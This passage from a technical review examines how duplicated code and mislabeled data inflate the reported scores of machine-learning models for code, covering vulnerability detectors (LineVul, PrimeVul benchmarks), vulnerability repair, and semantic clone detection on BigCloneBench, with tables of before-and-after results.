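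The tasks were to predict the next token in a file, a function's name, variable names, and the docstring (a short description of what a function does). For docstrings, Allamanis rescored the existing output of a published model using BLEU, which reflects how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference text.

| Task | Model | Measure | With cross-set duplicates | Without | Relative change |
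|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Simple neural model | Accuracy, all tokens | 55.1% | 49.1% | −11% |
| Next token | Simple neural model | Accuracy, identifiers | 17.7% | 8.6% | −51% |
| Next token | PHOG | Accuracy, identifiers | 61.4% | 48.9% | −20% |
| Next token | PHOG | Accuracy, string literals | 43.9% | 25.6% | −42% |
| Function name | code2vec | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% | −12% |
| Variable names | JsNice | Accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% | −37% |
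| Docstring | Sequence-to-sequence model | BLEU | 13.9 | 12.3 | −11% |

Removing the copies halved the simple model's accuracy on identifiers. Its accuracy with the copies was therefore 100% higher than without them, which is why Allamanis refers in the abstract to scores inflated by up to 100%.

Scores fall most on names and strings because they are rare. A model can learn from any file that a closing bracket follows an opening one, so a copy of the test file adds little. But a name like `copy_name` may occur only in one file and its copies. A model can't predict it from a general rule, though it can repeat the name if it has seen a copy. The simple model could output only the 10,000 most common tokens and was marked wrong on all others, so copies couldn't help it with the rarest names.

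The share of copies in a dataset doesn't determine how far a score falls. JsNice lost 37% of its score and code2vec only 12%, although their datasets have almost the same duplication factor, 20.7% and 20.2%.

One reason is that copied files can contain a disproportionate share of the variables in the test. Even if JsNice had named every variable in the copied files correctly, those files would have had to contain 31% of the test variables to raise its accuracy from 34.4% to 55.0%. Allamanis expected only about 24% of the test files to have a copy in the training set, so the copied files must have contained more variables on average than the others, as large libraries might.

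C#-19 is a dataset for a task in which a model chooses the right variable for a given place in the code. Its duplication factor is 10.6%, but only 0.5% of the places to fill were duplicates, because most of the copied files were partly generated and had few variables to choose between. Allamanis didn't test how duplicates affect scores on this task, since so few could hardly make a difference.

These models are small by today's standards, and larger ones can gain more from copies, as the capacity experiment showed.

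### LineVul on four vulnerability datasets

The way researchers prepared data for early vulnerability detectors often created duplicates. Some cut programs into slices, each containing the statements related to one suspicious operation, and replaced names with generic tokens. Slicing could add the same statements to the dataset several times, and replacing names could make different code identical. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) found that this procedure produced datasets with more than 60% duplicate samples for two well-known detectors, VulDeePecker and SySeVR.

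Later detectors mostly read whole functions. In 2023, *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* tested one of these, LineVul, which is built on CodeBERT, a language model for code. The researchers ran it five times on each of four datasets, randomly splitting the data into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They scored it with and without the cross-set duplicates in the test set. They counted near-duplicates with the same label as duplicates, and found them using the function-level version of Allamanis's tool.

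| Dataset | Precision, with → without | Recall, with → without | MCC, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2A | 0.961 → 0.741 | 0.630 → 0.049 | 0.774 → 0.141 |
| Juliet | 0.939 → 0.962 | 0.945 → 0.799 | 0.909 → 0.814 |
| Devign | 0.680 → 0.651 | 0.428 → 0.399 | 0.284 → 0.244 |
| Big-Vul | 0.920 → 0.922 | 0.765 → 0.762 | 0.830 → 0.829 |

The drop in MCC was statistically significant for D2A, Juliet and Devign. It was largest for D2A, where 98% of the entries had a copy. But Devign's score still fell by 14%, although only 10% of its entries had a copy.

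Recall fell further than precision in three of the datasets, and D2A illustrates why. For every 1,000 vulnerable functions in its test set with the copies included, LineVul found 630, missed 370 and raised about 26 false alarms. Removing the copies mostly removes correct detections. Recall is correct detections divided by correct detections plus misses, and precision uses false alarms in place of misses. As correct detections are removed, the 370 misses therefore lower recall far more than the 26 false alarms lower precision.

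The same figures give a lower limit on how many of the vulnerable functions LineVul detected were copies. Even if all 370 missed functions in D2A stayed in the test set, a recall of 0.049 means that at most 19 of the 630 detected functions also stayed. At least 97% of the detected functions must therefore have had a near-duplicate in the training set. By the same reasoning, the share was at least 77% for Juliet and 11% for Devign.

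A model's lost opportunity to use memorized code may not explain the whole drop, because removing copies also changes the test set. It leaves fewer test items, only a few percent of the original number in D2A, so the new score is less precise. The remaining functions may also be harder, since routine code is copied more often than unusual code.

Class balance can also change, and MCC depends on it. A detector that finds 60% of vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones has an MCC of 0.65 on a test set where 10% of the functions are vulnerable, but 0.46 where 2% are. Its recall is the same on both because recall is calculated only from the vulnerable functions. LineVul's recall on D2A fell from 0.630 to 0.049, so a shift in class balance can't be the main reason for the drop there.

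The score of 0.141 may not be the best that LineVul can do on D2A. The training set still had duplicates within it, and a model trained on more varied data might do better.

### Why Big-Vul's score stayed the same

About 17% of the entries in Big-Vul have a near-duplicate with the same label, so roughly 14% of the test functions should have had one in the training set. Removing the near-duplicates did not change LineVul's score.

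This may be partly because most of the copies are safe functions, which make up 94% of Big-Vul. LineVul classifies nearly all safe functions correctly anyway, so removing some of them hardly changes the MCC.

Ding and colleagues found that, in a widely used split of Big-Vul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training set, ignoring spacing. Some of these copies carried the opposite label, which would mislead a model. If the same share applied to LineVul's tests, its recall must have been about 79% on the copied functions and 76% on the rest, so the copies gave it little advantage.

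LineVul more likely learned to recognize some feature of Big-Vul's vulnerable entries that is unrelated to copies or security. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, two researchers checked 70 of these entries by hand and judged only 54% of the labels correct. A detector that responded only to real flaws would therefore have a recall of at most about 0.54. LineVul's recall was 0.76, so it must also have flagged many functions mislabeled as vulnerable.

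Tests on other datasets support this. In *From Lab to Reality*, Lu and Lagaisse (2025) trained LineVul on Big-Vul after filtering out duplicate functions. Its F1 score was 91% on Big-Vul's test set, but 2% on Devign, 0% on Juliet and 13% on ICVul, which, like Big-Vul, consists of real security fixes.

In *Are Latent Vulnerabilities Hidden Gems for Software Vulnerability Prediction?* (2024), other researchers measured an average F1 of 0.29 to 0.36 for LineVul on Big-Vul, depending on whether and how they added functions with flaws that nobody had yet reported. The precision and recall in the 2023 experiment, which used the same detector and dataset, correspond to an F1 of 0.83. The 2024 study also used random 80:10:10 splits and removed from the test set any function that appeared in the training set. All three studies removed copies, so other choices in preparing Big-Vul must affect the score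 far more than its duplicates do.

A weak detector could also hide a drop in scores. The tool used in 2023 misses renamed copies of short functions, and any left in the data would have kept the score after removal too high. This probably matters less, because large drops still appeared on D2A and Juliet with the same tool.

### Identical code with conflicting labels

The study that tested LineVul also measured the effect of exact copies with opposite labels. It used only Type-1 clones here, since a small change in the code can justify a different label. After checking samples by hand, the researchers concluded that the "not vulnerable" label was usually the wrong one, so they removed the copies that carried it, first from the test set alone and then from both the training and test sets.

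| Dataset | Entries without a conflict | MCC, original data | MCC, clean test set | MCC, clean training and test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 99.9% | 0.826 | 0.835 | 0.833 |
| Devign | 99.1% | 0.285 | 0.311 | 0.289 |
| Juliet | 75.0% | 0.910 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| D2A | 53.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.748 |

LineVul at first found no vulnerable functions in D2A. Some code in the dataset appeared under both labels, and the model had learned to give it the more common one, "not vulnerable". Cleaning the test set alone couldn't undo that. The researchers had to remove these conflicts before they could run the experiment on cross-set duplicates, so the D2A scores in the earlier table come from partly cleaned data.

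The conflicts have a different cause in each dataset.

- Big-Vul counts a function as safe if a security fix changed its file but not the function itself. If someone later reports a flaw in that function, it enters the dataset again as vulnerable.
- In Devign, a fix can reach several branches of a project while the dataset's makers recognize it as a security fix in only one of them.
- D2A's checker gives the same warning for many successive versions of a function, and the label depends on whether a particular change made the warning disappear.
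- Juliet's helper functions are dangerous only when other code passes them certain values, so the same helper appears in both vulnerable and safe examples.

The label conflicts probably also explain why LineVul's precision on Juliet rose when the cross-set duplicates were removed. Cleaning the test set's labels raised precision from 0.937 to 0.998, so nearly all the false alarms were on code that appeared under both labels. Many of those entries probably also had copies with the same label, so removing the duplicates would have eliminated some of the false alarms.

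In the original Juliet data, copies with matching labels raise the MCC by about 0.1, and copies with conflicting labels lower it by almost as much.

### Removing copies from the training set instead

To tell whether a model scores well because it memorized the test items or because those items are easy, researchers have to change the training data, as Lee and colleagues did with web pages. *R+R* reports such an experiment on vulnerability repair, where a model receives a flawed function and has to write the fix. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the real fix exactly.

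The dataset combined Big-Vul and CVEfixes and had 6,776 training entries and 1,706 test entries. After removing repeats within each set, the researchers found that 796 of the remaining 1,615 test entries (49%) were also in the training set. They removed these 796 from the test set in one experiment and from the training set in another. Each score is the average over six training runs with different random starting points.

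| Model | Original data | Copies removed from the test set | Copies removed from the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 40.4% | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| CodeBERT | 33.2% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.5% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| UniXcoder | 41.0% | 9.1% | 4.8% |

VulRepair repaired about 13% of the test functions that had no copy in the training set. Its score on the original data was 40%, so it must have repaired roughly 70% of the functions that did have a copy. After the copies were removed from the training set, it repaired only about 144 of the 1,615 test functions. Even if all 144 were among the 796 that used to have copies, its success rate on those 796 would have fallen from roughly 70% to 18%.

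The functions hadn't changed, so the higher scores before the copies were removed can't be explained just by the functions being easy. The smaller training set must account for some of the fall, but it still had 4,387 of its 5,183 distinct entries. Memorization is the only plausible reason for most of the fall.

Removing the copies from the training set also changed the ranking, and UniXcoder fell from the highest score to the lowest.

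Copies raise repair scores more than detection scores because a copied repair example contains the entire fix, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. A copied detection example supplies only one of two labels, which the model might have gotten right anyway. The experiment removed only exact copies, so near-duplicates may still have raised the scores measured after removal.

Other results for VulRepair also show lower accuracy without the copies. According to *R+R*, a study that used data with copies reported 29.65% accuracy when the model could suggest only one fix per function. Another study, which removed the cross-set duplicates, reported 12.28%.

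The low scores partly reflect a lack of training data. On the cleaned data, from which the researchers had also removed entries that differed only in the stated kind of flaw, the models' accuracy was between 5% and 10%. It rose to between 19% and 26% when the researchers first trained the models on a deduplicated collection of more than half a million ordinary bug fixes.

*From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, the study of passwords and keys left in source code, also isolates the effect of copies, and it separates exact copies from near-duplicates. Only 31.6% of the entries in its dataset were unique, 9.4% were near-duplicates, and the rest had exact copies. The researchers compared models on the original data, on data with the exact copies reduced to one each, and on a test set of unique entries only. The difference between the second and third results shows how much near-duplicates add to scores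 after the usual removal of exact copies.

### PrimeVul and the fall from 68% to 3%

The best-known drop in a vulnerability detector's score comes from Ding and colleagues' 2024 PrimeVul paper. The seven-billion-parameter StarCoder2 had an F1 score of 68.26% on Big-Vul and 3.09% on PrimeVul. The abstract reports this result next to a description of duplicates and other faults in older datasets, so a reader could easily take it as the effect of removing copies.

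Ding and colleagues measured how many of the vulnerable test functions in older datasets had an identical copy in the training set, ignoring spacing. The share was 18.9% in CVEfixes, 12.7% in Big-Vul, 3.3% in DiverseVul and 0.6% in CodeXGLUE, which is the Devign dataset under another name. The result depends heavily on how a copy is defined, since 10% of Devign's entries have a near-duplicate with the same label.

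But the 3.09% comes from a model trained on Big-Vul and tested on PrimeVul, so it also reflects the change of dataset. StarCoder2's F1 was 18.05% when it was trained on PrimeVul itself. The other models also scored higher when trained on PrimeVul.

| Model | Trained and tested on Big-Vul | Trained on Big-Vul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 64.9% | 5.8% | 19.7% |
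| CodeBERT | 62.9% | 4.5% | 20.9% |
| UniXcoder | 65.5% | 1.9% | 21.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 68.3% | 3.1% | 18.1% |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3% | 1.9% | 19.6% |

The fairer comparison is therefore between 68% and 18%. That 50-point gap is still very large, but the datasets differ in at least four ways: the copies, the class balance, the labels and how the data is split.

F1 doesn't count safe functions that a model correctly leaves unflagged, so removing copies from the test set can lower it only by removing correct detections. Based on the published figures, if StarCoder2 had correctly flagged every vulnerable Big-Vul function with an exact copy in the training set, removing those functions would lower its F1 from 68% to about 64%. Removing near-duplicates could lower it further, but doing so made no difference to LineVul on Big-Vul.

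Class balance probably matters more. About 5.8% of the functions in Big-Vul are vulnerable, compared with 2.7% of those in PrimeVul's test set. StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 on Big-Vul imply that it found about 71% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged about 2.2% of the safe ones. With the same rates on a test set with PrimeVul's balance, its F1 would be about 56%, because a larger share of the functions it flagged would be safe.

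Most of the gap must then come from the labels, the split and the code itself. Ding and colleagues cite an estimate, based on a stricter standard than the 54% above, that only 25% of Big-Vul's vulnerable labels are correct. They found that PrimeVul's two labeling methods were right for 86% and 92% of the functions they checked. A model trained on PrimeVul can no longer raise its score by learning Big-Vul's labeling mistakes.

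*VulValidate*, the label audit described earlier, also compared five detectors before and after correcting the labels. F1 fell for all five on Big-Vul and for four on DiverseVul. The correction also changed which functions remained in the data, and each detector was trained only once, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

PrimeVul's split also makes the test harder. It puts the oldest 80% of the code changes in the training set and the newest 10% in the test set, and keeps functions from the same change together. If one change fixes the same mistake in five functions, a random split can put some of them in the training set and others in the test set, even if no two of them count as copies.

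### The latest results on PrimeVul

Scores on PrimeVul have risen since 2024, but the figures come from several different tests. A program that flags every function gets an F1 of 67% on a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, but only about 5% on PrimeVul's full test set.

A detector called VulnAgent-R2 has reached an F1 of 0.39 on the full test set, according to *SBVUL* (2026). That is nearly twice the score of the models fine-tuned in 2024. The same detector scores 0.70 on DiverseVul.

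*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports an F1 of 77.2% for a detector given a language model's explanation along with the code. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the code, scored 75.0%. Both results are for a selection of 526 PrimeVul functions, so they aren't comparable with scores on the full test set of 25,911 functions.

Most recent work uses PrimeVul's pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. A model gets credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and not the repaired one, so recognizing the function isn't enough.

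In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) tested seven language models on 200 of these pairs. The best, Grok 4.3, got 18% right. A Qwen model with only eight billion parameters got 17%, more than Claude Opus 4.8 (9%) and GPT-5.2 (8%). Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of the pairs right on average.

The models did worse than coin flips because they usually gave both versions the same answer. On a larger set of 1,000 pairs, GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 53%. When the models gave different answers, they were usually right. Claude Opus 4.8 labelled both versions correctly in 17.7% of the pairs and both incorrectly in 1.9%, while coin flips would make these two outcomes equally common.

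Cichoń and Dmitruk also found that F1 depends mainly on how often a model flags code. Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both samples, and only 0.16 with the share of correct pairs. GPT-5.2 had the highest or joint highest F1 on five of the six benchmarks but never ranked above fifth of the seven models for correct pairs.

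The code contains more information about whether it is vulnerable than the models' answers suggest. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of six open models, and it ranked the vulnerable version above the repaired one in 78% of pairs of equal length. The models' own answers, scored the same way, were right only 50 to 57% of the time. Both figures are for ranking two versions, which is easier than judging each alone.

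Extra training and better instructions help somewhat. In *MiST* (2026), language models trained on security texts and then on PrimeVul got 19.2% of the pairs right with eight billion parameters and 21.3% with 32 billion. Ordinary Qwen models with the same PrimeVul training got 13.5% and 18.2%. In *MetaVul* (2026), an automatic search for better ways to organize a detector's work raised the number of pairs GPT-4o got right from 74 of 435 to 103, or 24%.

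None of these results measures the effect of copies, because nobody ran the same models on a version of PrimeVul with its duplicates restored. They show that scores can stay low after exact copies are removed, and that the choice of measure can change a score by more than any plausible effect of duplication. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests, the F1 was 29 to 59 percentage points higher than the share of correct pairs for the same answers.

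### Other recent comparisons

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 report large drops on stricter tests without separating copies from other causes.

Li and colleagues trained UniXcoder on various datasets and tested it on BenchVul, a new collection of vulnerable functions and their fixes that shares no entries with the training data. The model trained on Big-Vul was 77.6% accurate on Big-Vul's own test set and 51.9% accurate on BenchVul, where guessing gives 50%. For the model trained on CVEfixes, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 60.7%.

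Some scores rose, however. A model trained on TitanVul, the researchers' own cleaned dataset, scored 58.4% on TitanVul and 76.7% on BenchVul. Moving to unfamiliar code can't make a model better, so BenchVul must be easier for it in some way. Language models wrote some of BenchVul's functions to illustrate particular flaws, which may make those flaws easier to spot. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the fall for Big-Vul doesn't measure how much copies had inflated the first score.

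Lu and Lagaisse collected 200 vulnerabilities in Linux and Chromium that were made public from May 2025 onward, later than any of the training data. They tested LineVul and another detector, ReVeal, on all 13,326 functions in the affected files. The F1 scores were between 3.5% and 8.7%. The score of LineVul trained on Big-Vul fell from 91% to 6.9%.

Lu and Lagaisse had already removed duplicates from the data used for the 91% score, so copies they could detect did not contribute to this drop. Class balance did contribute, since only about 2% of the new functions were vulnerable. Flagging every new function as vulnerable would have given an F1 of 3.9%, higher than some of the trained detectors achieved.

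*JavaVulBench* (2026) compares two ways of splitting a set of Java functions. UniXcoder's F1 was 0.446 with a random split and 0.298 when no project appeared in both the training and test sets. CodeBERT's F1 fell to 0 when projects were kept apart because it labeled every function safe. Keeping projects apart removes many duplicates between the two sets, but it also tests the model on unfamiliar libraries and programming styles.

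A score of 0 may come from a badly placed threshold, even if the model has learned more than its training examples. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) tested a detector on functions newer than its training data, keeping the threshold chosen on the validation set. Every vulnerable function scored below that threshold, so the detector flagged none of them, and its recall and F1 were both 0. Its risk scores still separated vulnerable from safe functions to some extent. When one of each was picked at random, the vulnerable function had the higher score 78% of the time.

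## Can code that does the same thing in different ways be kept out of a test?

Type-4 clones, which do the same thing but are written differently, are easy to keep out of a test when a dataset records which task each piece of code solves, because researchers can put all the solutions to a task on the same side of the train-test split. Datasets of functions taken from real projects rarely record this, so someone has to find the clones first. Published scores make clone detectors look more reliable at this than they are.

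### Why no detector can be right about every pair

A perfect detector of equivalent code cannot exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. The problem is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. For any program P and input x, we can write one function that runs P on x, ignores the result and returns 0, and another that only returns 0. The two behave alike exactly when P stops on x, so a detector that was right about every pair could tell whether any program stops on any input.

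People can still prove that particular pairs are equivalent. Lin and Chen (2026), in *OEIS-Equiv*, assembled 200 pairs of short programs. The two programs in each pair compute the same sequence of whole numbers, but an automated search found one and a language model wrote the other. Lin and Chen produced a proof for every pair in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs ranged from 9 to 1,012 lines, and standard automatic methods could prove only 21 of the pairs. Proof is therefore not yet a practical way to clean a dataset of thousands of ordinary functions, which also change memory, read files and call other code.

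### Tests, graphs and learned representations

Most detectors look for evidence that two pieces of code do the same thing rather than trying to prove it. The most direct evidence comes from running both on the same inputs. To build FEMPD, a dataset of Java functions described by Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, researchers looked for functions that pass each other's tests. Three judges then checked the pairs by hand, which left 1,342 equivalent pairs.

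Tests can match code that has no text in common, including the loop and recursive versions of `copy_name`. They work very well on simple functions. Lin and Chen kept only pairs that gave the same results on 207 inputs, then proved that all 200 pairs in a random sample were equivalent. But tests can also link a flawed function to its repair. The original `copy_name` and the version with the added check behave differently only when `size` is below 1. Even then both return 0, so a test would have to inspect the destination memory to detect the difference. Tests also need code that runs, and many functions in vulnerability datasets can't be compiled on their own.

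A second approach compares program dependence graphs, in which each statement is a node. An arrow leads from one statement to another if the second uses a value the first computes, or if the first controls whether the second runs. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, the first paper on semantic clones defined them as code with matching parts in these graphs. Swapping two statements that don't affect each other leaves the graph unchanged, so this method would match the two fragments from bison that differ only in their names and the order of two lines. It would miss the recursive `copy_name`, because a function that calls itself has a different graph from a loop. It would also miss two sorting functions that use different algorithms.

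Learned detectors turn each function into an embedding and link functions whose embeddings are close. In *Type-IV Code Clone Detection via Layer-Wise Non-Contrastive Representation Learning*, Marchezan, Delcourt and colleagues (2026) trained such a detector using only pairs of clones. The training rewards the model for giving both clones in a pair similar embeddings. The model could do this by giving every function the same embedding, so the training also requires each number in the embedding to vary between functions and to carry different information from the other numbers.

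On GPTCloneBench, where GPT-3 rewrote existing functions, the detector's F1 ranged from 0.87 for C to 0.98 for C#. These scores use the similarity threshold that gave the highest MCC in each case, which a user couldn't determine without labeled data. Functions that a language model rewrote may also be easier to match than functions that two programmers wrote independently.

Results can depend heavily on the choice of embedding model. *Identifying and Characterizing Semantic Clones of Solidity Functions* (2026) reports a test on functions from blockchain programs written in Solidity. The researchers compared embeddings of summaries that ChatGPT-4o wrote for each function. One embedding model found 93% of the clones but rejected none of the non-clones. Another found only 31% of the clones but rejected 84% of the non-clones. Labeling a random 31% of all pairs as clones would reject 69% of the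 non-clones, so even the second model was only somewhat better than chance.

Cleaning a whole dataset is harder still, because almost all pairs of functions are unrelated. For example, 9,000 training functions and 1,000 test functions form nine million train-test pairs. A detector that wrongly links 1% of unrelated pairs would link the average test function to about 90 unrelated training functions. Removing every linked test function would leave almost no test set. Testing the detector on a benchmark in which half the pairs are clones would not reveal this problem.

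### How BigCloneBench was built

Researchers have trained and scored many learned clone detectors on BigCloneBench, the Java collection that Sajnani and colleagues used to test SourcererCC. Its judges looked at single functions, never at pairs, so it's misleading to describe it as millions of manually checked pairs. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe how its makers built it.

1. They chose 43 common functionalities, such as copying a file, and wrote 101 example functions.
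2. They searched 2.5 million Java files for words and patterns typical of each functionality, which produced 77,933 candidate functions.
3. Judges marked whether each candidate contained the functionality. A function counted even if it also did unrelated things. A single judge decided 88% of the cases.
4. The makers paired all accepted and example functions for the same functionality with each other, which produced 8.9 million clone pairs. Pairing the example functions with the rejected candidates gave 288,000 non-clone pairs.
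5. A program sorted the clone pairs by how similar their text was.

The program first separated the Type-1 and Type-2 clones. It sorted the rest into the similarity bands from the first section, plus one for very strong Type-3 clones, which share at least 90% of their lines or tokens. The band that matters for semantic clones is weak Type-3/Type-4, for pairs that share less than half. It holds 8.5 million pairs, 95% of the total.

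Steps 3 and 4 together create many doubtful pairs. For example, BigCloneBench accepts both a three-line function and a 762-line function as copying a file, and so labels them as clones, although the longer one copies a file only as a small part of its work.

### The 93% of pairs that aren't clones

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul drew 406 pairs from the weakest band and checked whether the two functions in each pair had the same main functionality. They first judged the pairs separately, and agreed on accepting 23 and rejecting 341. After discussing the other 42, they had accepted 27 pairs in total and rejected 379 (93.3%). They then gave the pairs to the language model GPT-4o, and its answers differed from theirs on 12. For one of these, its output identified an error in a palindrome-checking function that both researchers had missed.

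The 93% figure depends on a stricter definition of a clone than BigCloneBench's, which only requires two functions to share a functionality. Many of the rejected pairs are correctly labeled under that looser definition. But a detector trained on them learns to link functions that do mostly different things, and using it to clean a dataset would remove many functions that aren't copies.

SourcererCC found almost none of the pairs in this band, but most of those pairs weren't clones by the usual definition of Type-4, so its real recall there was probably higher than reported. The high scores of learned detectors are more of a concern. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul reviewed 179 papers that used BigCloneBench and found that the wrong labels put the results of 139 in doubt.

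They give the example of a detector with a reported precision of 99.8% and recall of 88.3% in the weakest band, for an F1 of 93.7%. They calculate that its true F1 is 6.3% if only 6.7% of the labeled clones are real. That figure is too low because the calculation reduces recall along with precision. If the detector flags real and mislabeled clones at the same rate, it still finds 88.3% of the real ones, and its F1 is about 12%. Either way, it has mostly learned to reproduce BigCloneBench's labels.

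### What a linear model could learn from names

In *Assessing and Improving an Evaluation Dataset for Detecting Semantic Code Clones*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2022) identified one thing that detectors could have learned from these labels. They built a deliberately crude detector that receives only a list of the words in a function and the kinds of statement it contains, such as "for" or "if", without their order or how they fit together. A single linear layer turns each item on the list into a vector, and the largest value at each position across these vectors forms the embedding.

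| Detector | F1 on BigCloneBench | F1 on OJClone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| ASTNN | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| TBCCD | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| FA | 0.96 | not tested |

The other three are deep neural networks that use the structure of the code. On BigCloneBench, they scored at most 0.03 higher than the linear model. On OJClone, a collection of students' C programs, the linear model scored far lower than they did.

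The difference comes from the search in step 2, which looked for typical words, so functions with the same functionality tend to share names. For example, functions that compute a secure hash often contain `MessageDigest` and `digest`. Yu and colleagues listed the 20 most frequent names for each functionality. The average Jaccard similarity of these lists between functionalities was 0.038 in BigCloneBench and 0.469 in OJClone, where students use names like `i` and `j` for every task.

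Yu and colleagues then replaced many of the names in BigCloneBench with generic ones. According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, the F1 of the deep detectors fell by 16 to 27% when they were trained on the original names and tested on the generic ones. The detectors still did well when the training data had generic names too, so they can use structure, but they apparently rely on names when names are enough.

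### Millions of pairs from a few thousand functions

BigCloneBench also has millions of pairs but far fewer functions, because each function appears in many pairs. For copying a file, 3,084 accepted functions and six examples form 4.8 million clone pairs, more than half of the total. The version that Yu and colleagues used has 9,134 functions covering ten functionalities. The version in CodeXGLUE, a widely used set of benchmarks, has 9,126 functions and 1.7 million pairs. Only 336,090 of the 561,521 clone pairs in the CodeXGLUE version are distinct, and the other 40% are repeats.

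Yu and colleagues put 913 functions in the test set, which form 416,328 pairs. These provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would, because each function appears in 912 of them. One function that the detector handles poorly can cause hundreds of errors.

The usual split also puts the same tasks in both the training and test sets. Yu and colleagues followed earlier work in dividing the functions at random, so no function was in both sets. But the 7,308 training functions covered only ten tasks, so the detector had been trained on many examples of almost every task in the test. It could sort functions by task and call any two with the same task clones. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul calculate that a detector that only recognized functions for copying files would find at least 55% of the pairs in the weakest band.

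### Functionalities that the detector hasn't seen

Researchers can keep whole functionalities out of the training set and test on those. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities?*, did this with OJClone, which has 500 solutions to each of 104 programming tasks. They divided the tasks into seven groups, trained a detector on one group, and tested it on that group and on each of the others. The detector ASTNN had an average F1 of 0.96 on tasks from its training group and 0.42 on new tasks. Another detector, TBCCD, scored 0.96 and 0.48.

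The detectors had still learned something that applied to new tasks. With about 15 tasks in a group, only one random pair in 15 is a clone, so calling every pair a clone would give an F1 of about 0.12. Training on 89 tasks raised F1 on new tasks to 0.61 for ASTNN and 0.63 for TBCCD, although most of the gain had come by 45 tasks.

Kitsios, Sovrano and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on BigCloneBench in *Detecting Semantic Clones of Unseen Functionality*. They first selected a balanced set of 4,600 pairs with 23 functionalities, so that one functionality, copying files, would not dominate the results. In one test, they held out each functionality in turn. In another, they trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, which pairs Stack Overflow answers to the same question. In a third, they swapped the two datasets.

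| Detector | F1, familiar functionalities | F1, one functionality held out | F1, trained on BigCloneBench, tested on SemanticCloneBench | F1, the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0% | 85.5% | 65.7% | 63.2% |
| ASTNN | 93.8% | 77.3% | 65.2% | 42.7% |
| CodeGrid | 97.8% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 49.8% |

F1 fell by an average of 31 percentage points across the nine tests. Half the pairs in these test sets are clones, so calling every pair a clone gives an F1 of 67%, which is higher than the scores of about 65%. In the last two columns, the detectors' accuracy was between 49% and 52%, about the same as random guessing.

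All three detectors scored at least 92% on the balanced selection with an ordinary random split, so the selection didn't cause the fall. Changing the dataset can also introduce other differences, such as looser labels. Kitsios and colleagues examined 37 pairs of file-copying code, labelled as clones, that one retrained detector had rejected but the original had accepted. By the strict definition, 33 of the 37 weren't clones.

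A different training method recovered much of the loss in one case. Kitsios and colleagues trained CodeBERT to move the embeddings of clones together and those of non-clones apart, rather than to output a yes or no. Its accuracy on SemanticCloneBench rose from 50% to 85%. So a detector trained on BigCloneBench can generalize to other code, but its score on familiar functionalities doesn't show whether it does.

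### How language models do

General-purpose language models depend less on the functionalities in a clone dataset because they don't need to train on one. Kitsios and colleagues gave three of these models one clone pair and one non-clone pair as examples, taken either from the functionality being tested or from others. Taking the examples from other functionalities lowered F1 by only 2 to 5 points. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on BigCloneBench, but between 0.95 and 0.99 on OJClone.

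*An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (Zhu, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.943 on Java programs from CodeNet, a collection of solutions to contest problems. On BigCloneBench pairs with the same range of similarity, its F1 was 0.52 lower on average. Among labelled clones with less than 20% similarity, it found 90% of those from CodeNet but only one of the 140 from BigCloneBench. Wrong labels could explain much of this, since most of the pairs labelled as clones in BigCloneBench's weakest band are not clones.

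A model can score highly on tests built from contest programs just by recognizing what each program is for, because the non-clones are solutions to different problems. In *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) removed this shortcut by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 83 to 93% of these pairs, depending on the programming language, and accepted 80 to 84% of the pairs of correct solutions, so it did more than recognize the problem.

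Mistral, a small model with seven billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.934 on the CodeNet programs with the best of the four prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried. But in the tests by Sun and colleagues, it classified 97 to 98% of the incorrect solutions as equivalent to the correct ones. Although the two studies used different prompts, Mistral most likely based its answers on whether programs addressed the same problem, not on whether they solved it correctly.

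Equivalence is also harder to judge between independently written programs than between a program and its renamed copy. Sun and colleagues tested o4-mini on both kinds of pair from *EquiBench* (2025), and it correctly judged 91% of the pairs made by renaming variables and 82% of the independently written ones.

Proving equivalence is a stricter test than giving a verdict. Lin and Chen asked six models to prove the 200 pairs equivalent in Lean, in one attempt and with no chance to check their work. The best, MiniMax-M3, proved three. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had written one of the two programs in every pair, proved none. These results are a poor guide to what models can do with tools, and none of the six models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026), which uses a simpler proof format, feedback raised the share of proofs accepted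 from 40.5% to 73.5% for GPT-6-Luna and from 53.0% to 79.5% for GLM-5.3.
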